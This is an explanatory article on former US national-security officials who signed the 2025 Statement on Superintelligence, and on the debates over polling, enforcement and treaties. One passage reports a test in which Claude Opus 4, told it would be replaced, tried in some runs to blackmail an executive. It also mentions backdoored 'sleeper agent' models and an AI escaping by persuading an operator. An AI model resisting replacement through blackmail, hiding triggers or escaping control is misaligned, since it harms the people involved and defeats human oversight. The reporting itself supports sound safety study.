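# Former national-security officials who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

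## The statement and the officials who signed it

The Statement on Superintelligence is a short public appeal to prohibit building AI systems far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit founded in 2014 that campaigns on the large-scale risks of powerful technologies, published it on 22 October 2025. AI scientists, religious leaders, actors and politicians signed it, as did a few former senior American defence and national-security officials. The best known of these officials are Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's National Security Adviser. In an earlier open letter, published in March 2023, FLI asked AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, but the laboratories carried on.

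### What the signatories asked for

The statement itself is one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last at least until scientists widely agree that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not commit to lifting the prohibition once both conditions are met.

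The web page of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence in a paragraph of context above that sentence. The term means AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which many leading companies have said they want to build within the coming decade. The same paragraph lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties to human extinction. The list includes national security but doesn't elaborate on it.

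Discussions of superintelligence often use two other terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and loss of control. AGI usually means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, though writers set the bar in different places. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use it for systems at human level in every cognitive domain, which they think would probably come before superintelligence. Press coverage of the statement did not always distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* treated them as the same thing, though Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* kept them apart. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably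 stop or correct it. The word "controllably" in the statement's first condition refers to this danger.

FLI's own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI able to outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (The release is now dated 27 March 2026, but it is the launch announcement. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, quoted the same remarks in Fortune on the morning of 22 October 2025.) A system that beat everyone alive at mathematics, programming and persuasion but was hopeless at running a long project with other people might well count as superintelligence under "most", but would not under "essentially all". The organisers gave TIME another definition, a system that can surpass human performance on "all useful tasks".

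The statement does not say who would enforce the prohibition. It mentions no government, treaty body or company, so Nolan was interpreting it when he wrote that the letter calls on the leading laboratories to halt. It also sets no technical threshold, such as a test score or an amount of computing power, past which a developer would be breaking the rule. It is therefore unclear where ordinary AI research stops and the "development of superintelligence" starts. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality, argues that legislators drafting such laws would struggle to define in computational terms how like a human mind a machine may become. The statement also does not specify who would judge when scientists have reached consensus, or whether public buy-in would be measured by a poll, a vote in Congress or something else.

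According to TIME, the organisers kept the text minimal so that very different people could sign it, and Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, thinks nothing will change unless regulation follows. Critics soon faulted the statement for its lack of detail.

The statement's wording leaves open how a prohibition would work in practice. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that wants superintelligence stopped, describe one form it could take. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would track AI chips from the factory onwards and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100s, about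 $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. It would also restrict research into better training algorithms, since those could make the computing limits useless.

These limits would immediately restrict AI development. According to figures cited by Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, each used roughly four or five times the limit on training computation, and nobody calls either model superintelligent. The limit is deliberately low because no one knows how much training produces a dangerous system.

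Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who signed the statement, by contrast read it as a principle rather than a policy. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, posted under the name thezvi, he took the principle to be that people should not, under present conditions, do things that have a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He says it does not call for a pause now or an end to building ordinary AI. The statement's one sentence is compatible with both his reading and a worldwide system of chip inspections, so a signature alone does not show which the signer had in mind.

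Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, offered a mild reading of the statement. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he wrote in a comment that Hardin included in the release. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. His description fits the first condition well. Medicines regulators work in much the same way, and few people describe an unapproved drug as banned. It does not really fit the second condition, though, because public buy-in is not a safety measure. If scientists agreed that a design was safe and the public still said no, the prohibition would stand. The Future of Life Institute did not keep to Russell's distinction either, and titled its October 2025 newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

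### The poll that FLI released with it

FLI presented its own evidence on public buy-in, and some of that evidence is better than the use FLI made of it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that was close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. They also read that critics warn of extreme risks, that proponents promise enormous benefits, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The results therefore show the views of people who had just read a briefing that included a contested forecast.

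One of the three figures that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) led with is that 64% of respondents would either rule out superhuman AI for good or hold it back until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that number: 30% answered "never" and 34% would allow development once those conditions were met. (Transformer, an AI news site, disclosed that FLI funds its publisher.) So nearly half of the 64% want something stricter than the statement, and the rest want roughly its first condition. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports another of the figures, that 73% favour "slow, heavily regulated" development, while 12% oppose strong regulation. On a separate question, 64% also backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until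 it is proven safe.

The third figure is the weak one. The 5% chose development "as quickly as possible", but FLI presented them as the share of Americans who support the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, subtracted the figure from 100 and said in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Another answer on offer was development through normal business processes, which arguably describes what AI companies were already doing. Bryson Gillette grouped the two answers as "bought in" to continued development under current conditions, and for superhuman AI that group came to 16%. A further 16% were ambiguous. Tegmark's 95% includes people who were ambiguous, people who were unsure and the roughly one in ten who were content with business as usual.

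Answers to another question in the survey, on approaches to regulation, suggest the same conclusion. Among the respondents who scored lowest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 39% supported unrestricted development. That group was 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were nearly 6% of all respondents.

None of this supports the case for racing ahead. People who were not bought in to superhuman AI outnumbered those who were by four to one, and the share not bought in rose to 72% among respondents who knew the most about current AI. FLI could have said that, and the survey would have supported it.

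### How many people signed

The number of signatories rose so quickly on the first day that news reports give different figures. TIME and CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* both reported more than 700, Engadget 800, Nolan more than 1,000 and Gizmodo more than 1,300. By that evening FLI claimed over 15,000 on social media, presumably because anyone could now add a name. thezvi recorded 32,214 a little later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported more than 50,000, and FLI's October newsletter gave "almost 65,000" in its text and rounded the figure up in its headline. *From Slaves to Synths?* gives about 68,000 for late 2025.

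After that, the published signature counts disagree. A list of open letters on the main website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed 134,015 signatures in February 2026 and exactly the same number in June, so that figure is not a running total for the middle of the year. The statement's own page showed 71,390 in July, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI does not explain the difference on either page. The lower number is easier to believe because it continues the earlier series and comes with a note of what it includes.

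Mullen and Rice were on the list of signatories from the first day, and thezvi found both among the first ten names on the front page.

### The officials

Mullen was Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, under George W. Bush and then Obama. The chairman is the most senior officer in the US armed forces and the president's principal military adviser, though he commands no troops. Rice was National Security Adviser from 2013 to 2017, coordinating foreign and defence policy from the White House. She later held a senior job outside national security, running Joe Biden's Domestic Policy Council from 2021 to 2023.

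Two less famous signatories, Jon Wolfsthal and Mark Beall, are among those whose comments Hardin collected in the press release. It lists Wolfsthal as Special Assistant to the President and Senior Director at the National Security Council, the White House body that Rice ran as adviser. The release omits the word "former"; he held the post under Obama, from 2014 to 2017, and worked on arms control and nonproliferation. The release gives no title for Beall, but the 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, lists him as former Director of AI Strategy and Policy at the Department of Defense. It is less clear when he held that job. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech in 2018 from his office in the Pentagon, but he may not have been in that post at the time.

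This list of four is based on FLI's release and news reports, not on a check of the full list of signatories, so there may well be others. Those sources name no retired officer besides Mullen, and no former defence or intelligence official from outside the United States. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who also signed, wrote of "hundreds of other prominent NatSec leaders, AI scientists, bipartisan political voices" and more, but his "hundreds" covers all these groups combined.

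Steve Bannon is hard to describe as a former security official, because his job was chief strategist to Donald Trump. He did have a seat on the National Security Council's principals committee for about two months in early 2017, and Nolan grouped him with Mullen under "policy and national security figures". Andy Weber, a former Assistant Secretary of Defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes, is on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 list, but that does not show that he signed the 2025 statement. The 2023 statement asked only that the world treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and called for no prohibition.

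## What the officials have said about AI risk

Only two of the four officials, Wolfsthal and Beall, gave a reason for signing in FLI's release. Hardin named the two most famous, Mullen and Rice, there but quoted neither them nor any other former security official. Beall, who was warning Congress about superintelligence four months before FLI published the statement, gave the fullest account of why a former official might sign.

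### Mullen and Rice

Neither Mullen nor Rice appears to have said publicly why they signed. Their many speeches and interviews may well include a remark about AI, but neither official is known for a position on it. They endorsed a single sentence, which people can agree to for different reasons. Mullen's signature is equally consistent with a fear of machines that nobody can switch off, of a war started by a software error, or of mass unemployment.

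Mullen signed as a private citizen, fourteen years after he retired in 2011, so his signature does not represent the military's position. His views on superintelligence also did not come from his time as chairman. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in neural networks, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons both came out in 2012, after he had left. His time in office may have taught him how armed forces behave when a rival seems close to a new weapon. That experience is relevant, but it can't be attributed to him as a reason for signing unless he gives that reason himself.

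Rice left government more recently. Her two years at the Domestic Policy Council overlapped with the Biden White House's early work on AI, including its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022. The White House science office wrote the *Blueprint*, which deals with issues such as discriminatory algorithms and privacy. Rice's role in it is unclear, and even a large role would reveal little about her view of superintelligence.

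In a dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon threatened to label the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to remove safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a letter of protest to Congress, dated 5 March. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, signed it, as did several retired admirals and three former service secretaries. None of the four officials signed it, but that may be only because nobody asked them. The letter includes several paragraphs of reasons and a request that Congress pass specific laws, so readers can learn much more about Hayden's views from his signature on it than about Mullen's from his signature on the one-sentence superintelligence statement.

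### Wolfsthal

In his comment in the release, Wolfsthal calls AGI a common challenge for humanity and does not want people to treat the debate as a fight between "so called doomers and optimists". His central demand is that any technology that could be smarter, faster and stronger than humanity and just as lethal "must not be unleashed" until its developers and their funders "know" that it "cannot escape human control".

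This differs from the statement he signed in three ways. He writes about AGI, though his description sounds more like superintelligence. He objects to unleashing the technology, whereas the statement would prohibit developing it. If a system could escape its developer's control during training or internal testing, a rule about release would come too late. He also wants developers and funders to have the necessary knowledge, while the statement relies on scientists in general. Companies have an interest in deciding that their own product is safe, so the statement is more cautious on this point.

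Wolfsthal asks for stronger evidence than the Statement on Superintelligence does. The statement calls for broad scientific consensus, which scientists can reach without proof. Wolfsthal wants to know that a system cannot escape, which requires ruling out every way it might, including ways nobody has thought of.

In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House committee on competition with China about a test of the company's model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. According to the hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), Clark also discussed "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular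 word or phrase triggers different behaviour. He estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single model for this. Clark found the testing reassuring because companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find. Testing is useful because it can reveal that a model is capable of misbehaving, but a clean result shows only that the model didn't misbehave in that test.

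A literal proof would need a precise definition of escape and a mathematical account of how the model behaves on any input. It would also have to cover the computers the model runs on and the people who operate them, because a system could escape by persuading an operator to let it out. Nobody can produce such a proof for today's models. Beall told the same committee why: "There is no science here. It is alchemy". He said developers grow AI systems more than they build them, and cannot open one up and reason about the details.

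Engineers of dangerous machines usually accept a very small risk of disaster rather than require none. Since 1968 the Pentagon's design standard for nuclear warheads has allowed a chance of accidental detonation of up to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and up to one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. Engineers can calculate these odds because they understand how the switches and explosives in a warhead can fail. If Beall is right about alchemy, no one could yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI system, let alone decide how low it should be.

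Taken literally, Wolfsthal's test might rule out AGI permanently. He probably meant, more loosely, that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build it. This position is reasonable and common in safety regulation, but someone would still have to decide how much proof is enough.

Wolfsthal, who comes to AI from nuclear policy, is director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists. Seven weeks before the statement appeared, he raised a much more immediate problem. In *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, Hirsh (2025) quoted him as saying that "as far as we can tell" the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. This danger doesn't require superintelligence, because officers could put too much trust in an ordinary program that misreads radar data.

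FLI, which organised the statement, also funded a project on AI and global risk at Wolfsthal's employer, the Federation of American Scientists. The two organisations held joint meetings on biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and the military use of AI. The federation's *Converging Risks*, published in May 2026, draws on those meetings. It attributes the danger more to the way AI interacts with other threats than to any one field or hostile actor. The project took 18 months, so it was probably under way when Wolfsthal signed.

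None of this suggests that he signed for money, and the grant doesn't affect the merits of his argument. But the release identified him by his White House post and left out the federation, which readers would need to know about to notice the connection. Because he was already connected to FLI, his signature is weaker evidence that FLI's concern had spread to new parts of the security world.

### Beall

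Beall explained his decision to sign in the release, writing that "prudence demands we listen" if researchers talk of extinction and industry leaders are building bunkers. He added that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be the ultimate expression of human hubris.

The main evidence here is the researchers' warnings, and the bunkers are poor evidence. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi displayed a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to "build a bunker before we release AGI". In his written testimony for that hearing, Beall (2025) wrote that the architects of these systems were "purchasing remote bunkers". The press report describes talk of building a bunker, which doesn't show that anyone bought one. A rich person who does buy one may be thinking of a pandemic or a war.

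Beall had been worried about AI for some time before he signed the 2025 statement. At the Pentagon he helped launch the Joint AI Center, and he later co-founded Gladstone AI, a company concerned with the security of the most advanced models. He is now president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Signing it was evidently compatible with working on AGI, since the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg of Google DeepMind; and Igor Babuschkin of xAI. The 2025 statement went further by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

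His signature was surprising, given how much he says about beating China. In a May 2025 talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he ranked AGI as a greater challenge than nuclear threats and great-power competition, and thought there might be only three years to act. He wanted to combine "acceleration and altruism" through stronger export controls, faster military adoption of AI and diplomacy with China. He was willing to nationalise AI development if necessary.

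Beall made his best attempt to reconcile these aims in his testimony the following month. He told the committee that the United States is in two races with China. One is for commercial dominance, with AI as a new tool for gaining an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and Beall wants America to win it. The other is a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time".

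Beall put the second half of this more strongly in his written testimony than in his opening remarks. He wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China may need a treaty. He left out both points when he spoke, saying instead that the United States must consider a "narrow dialogue" with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems looked imminent. He also changed "existential crisis" to "a crisis". The committee's chairman had just announced a new Cold War, and Beall may have judged that talk of a treaty would win little support.

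Whether his two aims are compatible depends on whether the winner of a race to superintelligence could control it. If the winner could, coming second would be terrible, and each country would have reason to hurry whatever the other did. Representative Ritchie Torres took this view at the hearing, predicting that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. If nobody could control it, a country would gain nothing by finishing first and would have reason to hold back even if its rival carried on, although the rival's success would still be a catastrophe.

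Beall draws on both the fear that nobody could control superintelligence and the fear that a hostile nation would use it. He warned of a crisis if *any* nation built it, which fits the first fear. But he also said "particularly a hostile nation", and spoke of systems "in the wrong hands or without guardrails" that could destroy power grids and develop incurable viruses. Talk of "wrong hands" fits the second fear, since who has a system matters only if they can control it. A person can hold both fears, but they call for different policies, and Beall did not say in his testimony which should give way if China refuses a deal.

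His practical answer is to slow China down. He told the committee that the two countries' relative speed is what matters, so America can adopt sensible federal safeguards and keep its lead if it also holds China back. He cited an estimate that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in the previous year. He backed a bill to help track chips after sale and another to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services. He also asked Congress to consider when a model becomes too dangerous to publish openly.

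These measures would gain time if they worked. Thomas Mahnken, another witness, who heads a defence think tank, supported export controls but warned that they would not be enough because Chinese industry would improve.

Beall's position faces a harder problem inside the United States. He wants American companies to dominate through "deregulation and acceleration", but the ones trying to build superintelligence use the same chips, staff and models for that as for their commercial products. Speeding them up in one of Beall's races therefore also speeds them up in the other, unless somebody can tell them where to stop.

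Representative Nathaniel Moran asked Beall what red line America could not allow China to cross. Beall named automated AI research, which is more specific than anything in the statement. He said the danger starts once an AGI-level system can "build itself and build its successors".

This line is awkward to hold, however, because a company trying to win the commercial race would also want automated research. Beall went on to propose government testing and more expertise inside government, which falls well short of stopping. He had earlier asked Congress for a classified programme to measure the risks of loss of control and weaponisation. Such a programme would be equally useful whether the government adopted a prohibition or pressed ahead carefully.

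Either Beall had hardened his position by October, or he read the statement as a goal that a verified agreement with China might one day achieve. The second seems more likely, since he had already raised the idea of a treaty and the statement does not specify how to reach the goal. He also continued to raise the subject of competition. Carrier Management (2026) reported in April on a meeting with members of Congress, one of whom asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". According to the article's paraphrase, Beall warned at the meeting that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress failed to act on key national-security concerns.

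### Comparing their reasons

Control is the one concern that Wolfsthal and Beall clearly share. Both also refuse to side with the pessimists. Beall told the committee that the country must not be "techno-optimist or doomers", and Wolfsthal took a similar position in the release. This position is probably sincere, and also sensible for former officials who still want Washington to listen to them. Beall's fears are broader than Wolfsthal's. He told Representative Ro Khanna that people might become "unemployable" as well as unemployed, and that the promised digital utopia of universal basic income could end in the gulag.

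Beall appealed to the Cuban missile crisis as a case of two superpowers stepping back from annihilation. Wolfsthal, a nuclear specialist, made no nuclear analogy in his comment. His institution, the Federation of American Scientists, does pursue the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), subtitled "Lessons from the Nuclear Age in the Era of Artificial Intelligence".

The comparison partly supports him, since bitter rivals did make a deal. But Kennedy and Khrushchev each controlled their own weapons and had a good idea of what those weapons would do. American aircraft could also photograph the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba. An agreement on superintelligence would need a similar way to check compliance, and Beall asks for "appropriate verification measures" without describing any. Mahnken added another difference at the hearing, saying that controls on nuclear technology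 worked fairly well because it was a well-defined set of materials and know-how held by a very small group of people.

Only Beall discusses China. In his comment, Wolfsthal calls AGI a challenge for all of humanity, which avoids the question of what America should do if others go ahead.

Neither man mentions public consent in the release, though it is one of the two conditions in the statement they signed. Beall had told Congress in June that polls showed the public was worried and wanted federal guardrails. He used this to argue for national rules in place of thousands of state ones, and did not suggest that the public should be able to veto a technology that scientists considered safe. Wolfsthal would allow AGI to be released once its developers and funders know it is under control, and he gives the public no part in the decision.

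## Why the signatures drew attention, and the argument over them

Press coverage mostly used the former officials to show how mixed the list of signatories was. NBC News mentioned former military leaders in the opening of its report, though FLI's release named only one, Mullen. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described the political signatories as ranging from Bannon to Rice and Mullen. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with Prince Harry, Meghan, Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and did not mention the former defence officials in its first lines.

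The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also emphasized the signatories' political diversity. In its October newsletter, it asked "who would've predicted Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signing the same open letter?" It listed Rice and Mullen among "political/media figures", along with the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Hardin opened the press release by praising a "politically diverse coalition" of scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and actors. FLI left readers to infer that Mullen, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, might know about dangerous weapons.

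### How much weight the signatures deserve

Neither Mullen nor Rice is an AI researcher, so Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, are better sources on whether developers could control a superintelligence. Mullen and Rice do have experience with agreements between hostile states. In 2010 Mullen backed New START, a treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear bases. Rice was National Security Adviser in 2015, when Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and international inspections to verify them. That experience should make them quicker than most to spot a hopeless arms-control proposal, but FLI's statement is a single sentence, with no inspections or penalties for them to assess.

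Agreement across parties is weaker evidence than the pairing of Bannon and Rice suggests. FLI wrote the statement to suit very different people, which partly explains the variety of signatories. The former security officials also added less to the political spread than Bannon and Beck did, since Rice and Wolfsthal both worked for Obama and Mullen served presidents of both parties. Still, concern beyond a single party matters because a prohibition might have to last for decades, through many changes of government.

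The signatures are more surprising as a break with the idea that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. Former officials who spent years preparing for rivals to cheat have an obvious reason to distrust a promise to stop. But it is unclear how far these four have broken with that idea. The statement doesn't address whether the United States should stop if China won't, so a former official could sign it believing that a prohibition would bind both countries or neither. Beall signed it while still hoping to beat China commercially.

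The four no longer hold office, and none of them can order a laboratory to stop. This limits their influence but has no bearing on whether they are right, so it is a poor objection to what they signed. A serving admiral could hardly have signed the statement.

A better objection is that signatures such as Mullen's come without an argument that readers can test. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, gave one in a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank. Browne (2026) argued that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should be able to agree, in principle, on a prohibition. This reasoning depends on governments believing that nobody could control superintelligence, because a government that expected to control it might well want to build it.

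### The dispute over enforcement

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House earlier in 2025, made the most developed case against the statement. He called it counterproductive and silly, according to thezvi, and argued that any worked-out version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for a podcast, reports that he still thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years.

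Ball believed that without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, even if one country had prohibited it. He thought coordination strong enough to stop everybody would be worse, because it would create an organisation with "essentially unchecked power".

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's view and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Krishnan had said that he did not expect AGI any time soon, let alone superintelligence. thezvi argued that people who think superintelligence is years away should expect a ban on it to have little effect on AI companies until then. That is true only if regulators can tell which projects are close to superintelligence. If they can't, they will have to set the limit well below superintelligence, which would make Krishnan's label fairer.

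Several people answered Ball, including Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander defended vague statements of intent, saying that they show people how many others share a concern and that somebody can then draw up specific plans. He also asked why the arrangement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball replied that he would have stayed silent if the statement "had just said 'we shouldn't do this ever'". He objected to the "until proven safe" part (his wording; the statement asks for scientific consensus) and could not see how existing research would proceed under such a rule.

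This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed. He had imagined that the drafters added the condition as a compromise, to appeal to people like Ball.

Ball's reaction is less odd than it sounds, because a conditional ban, unlike a permanent one, needs a test of safety and something to test. If researchers may not build anything close to superintelligence, it is hard to see how they would agree that someone could build it safely. If they may, the prohibition has a large exception. The comparison with medicines doesn't help, because regulators allow companies to make an unapproved drug and try it on volunteers. None of the replies that thezvi collected really solves this problem.

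Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" and conceded that it was not a detailed policy proposal. He also remembered hearing at OpenAI that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let it build the technology. If other developers think this way, they would treat public support as something to win through marketing.

Max Tegmark argued by analogy that campaigners against child labour were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody should sign a demand without knowing how it would work. Ball replied, also correctly, that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. When Britain barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833, the law helped British children even though other countries had no such rule and some mill owners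 broke it. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely even if it worked in most countries most of the time.

### What enforcement might involve

Scher and colleagues have written a detailed plan of the kind Ball said would not feel nice to sign, and parts of it are unpleasant. Besides the limits on training and chips, it would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips and have intelligence agencies search for hidden ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and governments would interview these people to check that they weren't doing it. If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt might last for decades.

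The plan would stop companies from making their general-purpose models more capable, which is most of what the leading laboratories do. People could still use existing models, and developers could still make specialised systems such as the software in self-driving cars.

The research limits are the hardest part of the plan to defend. Scher and colleagues want them because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. The plan's upper limit on training is 10²⁴ operations and its lower limit is 10²². At the estimated rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anybody could then train it without permission. The coalition would have to either stop the research or keep lowering its computation limits, eventually far enough that it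 had to inspect home computers.

Ball's phrase "unchecked power" only partly describes this coalition. America and China would each use their own intelligence services to monitor the other, and either could presumably leave. Smaller countries would have much less leverage, and a scientist whose subject the coalition had restricted would have even less. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people would then control it.

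That reply works only if superintelligence would give its owners overwhelming power. Ball told Tegmark that they disagree about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence, and this may be their underlying disagreement. Someone who expects superintelligence to be just another powerful technology will see the coalition as the greater threat.

### The nuclear precedent

Tristan Harris, who also signed, argued that China and the United States can make agreements when both see a threat to their existence. As an example, he said that at Xi Jinping's last meeting with Joe Biden, in November 2024, Xi personally asked to add an agreement that neither country would use AI in its nuclear command and control systems.

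The two leaders agreed to something narrower. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Command and control also includes the radars and satellites that detect an attack, the software that sorts their data and the links that carry orders. Both countries could put AI into all of these and keep their word as long as a person made the final decision, but an officer who trusted a faulty warning from these systems could still start a war.

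Jake Sullivan, who then held Rice's old job as National Security Adviser, described the agreement modestly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he called it the first such statement by the two countries and a basic principle to build from. He did not think anyone had been about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. When a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to join a similar declaration in Seoul, Sullivan would not explain the change and said to ask the Chinese. Harris may be right that the idea came from Xi, but Sullivan's briefing doesn't confirm it. He also said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

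The precedent shows that the two governments can agree on a principle about AI, but it offers little guidance on a prohibition. Neither leader gave up anything he wanted, since a president has every reason to keep the decision to launch for himself, whatever his rival does. The agreement therefore did not need inspectors. A ban on training would require both countries to give up something each may expect to make it richer and stronger, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

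Catching a cheat would also be difficult. The chips that train a new model can also run an old one, so no one can tell from a satellite photograph which a data centre is doing. Scher and colleagues consider remote checks on chips too immature to rely on, so their inspectors would need to be in the building. They also doubt voluntary declarations would satisfy anyone, because each country would assume the other was hiding chips.

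Trump and Xi have since agreed to go further. In September 2026 they agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had reached a broader understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, not only nuclear ones (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump was meanwhile rejecting global AI rules of any kind, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

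### Deterrence instead of prohibition

Seven months before FLI published the statement, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a different response to the same danger. It called superintelligence potentially the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. The three, who have ties to the technology industry and the security world, don't think voluntary pauses by industry can end the race between governments.

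Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on a threat they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that rushed to build superintelligence would endanger every other country if it lost control of the system, and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs, hacking its data centres or, as a last resort, bombing them. If every government expects this response, none will try. They think the world is already close to this situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

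Their strategy has two other parts. To keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips, guard the files that contain the most capable models and get companies to block malicious requests. To stay competitive, they would adopt AI in their armed forces and make more chips at home to depend less on Taiwan.

This argument is attractive mainly because it works whether or not anyone could control superintelligence, the question that Beall's testimony left open. It also needs no treaty. But governments would need to know what their rivals are doing, which is harder to learn through spying than through inspections. They would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on which projects are threatening enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting such thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no tidy solution. A mistake could lead to an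 air strike on a nuclear power's territory against a harmless data centre, such as one training a translation program.

The two approaches overlap, since both require governments to track chips and the coalition that Scher and colleagues propose could also use force to disrupt a rogue project. They differ mainly in whether governments agree on rules and inspections beforehand or each country decides for itself when to strike. Former security officials could reasonably support either.

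### Official policy since the statement

The US government has moved further from a prohibition since October 2025. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), issued an AI strategy. In it he told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not behave entirely as people intend (Department of War, 2026).

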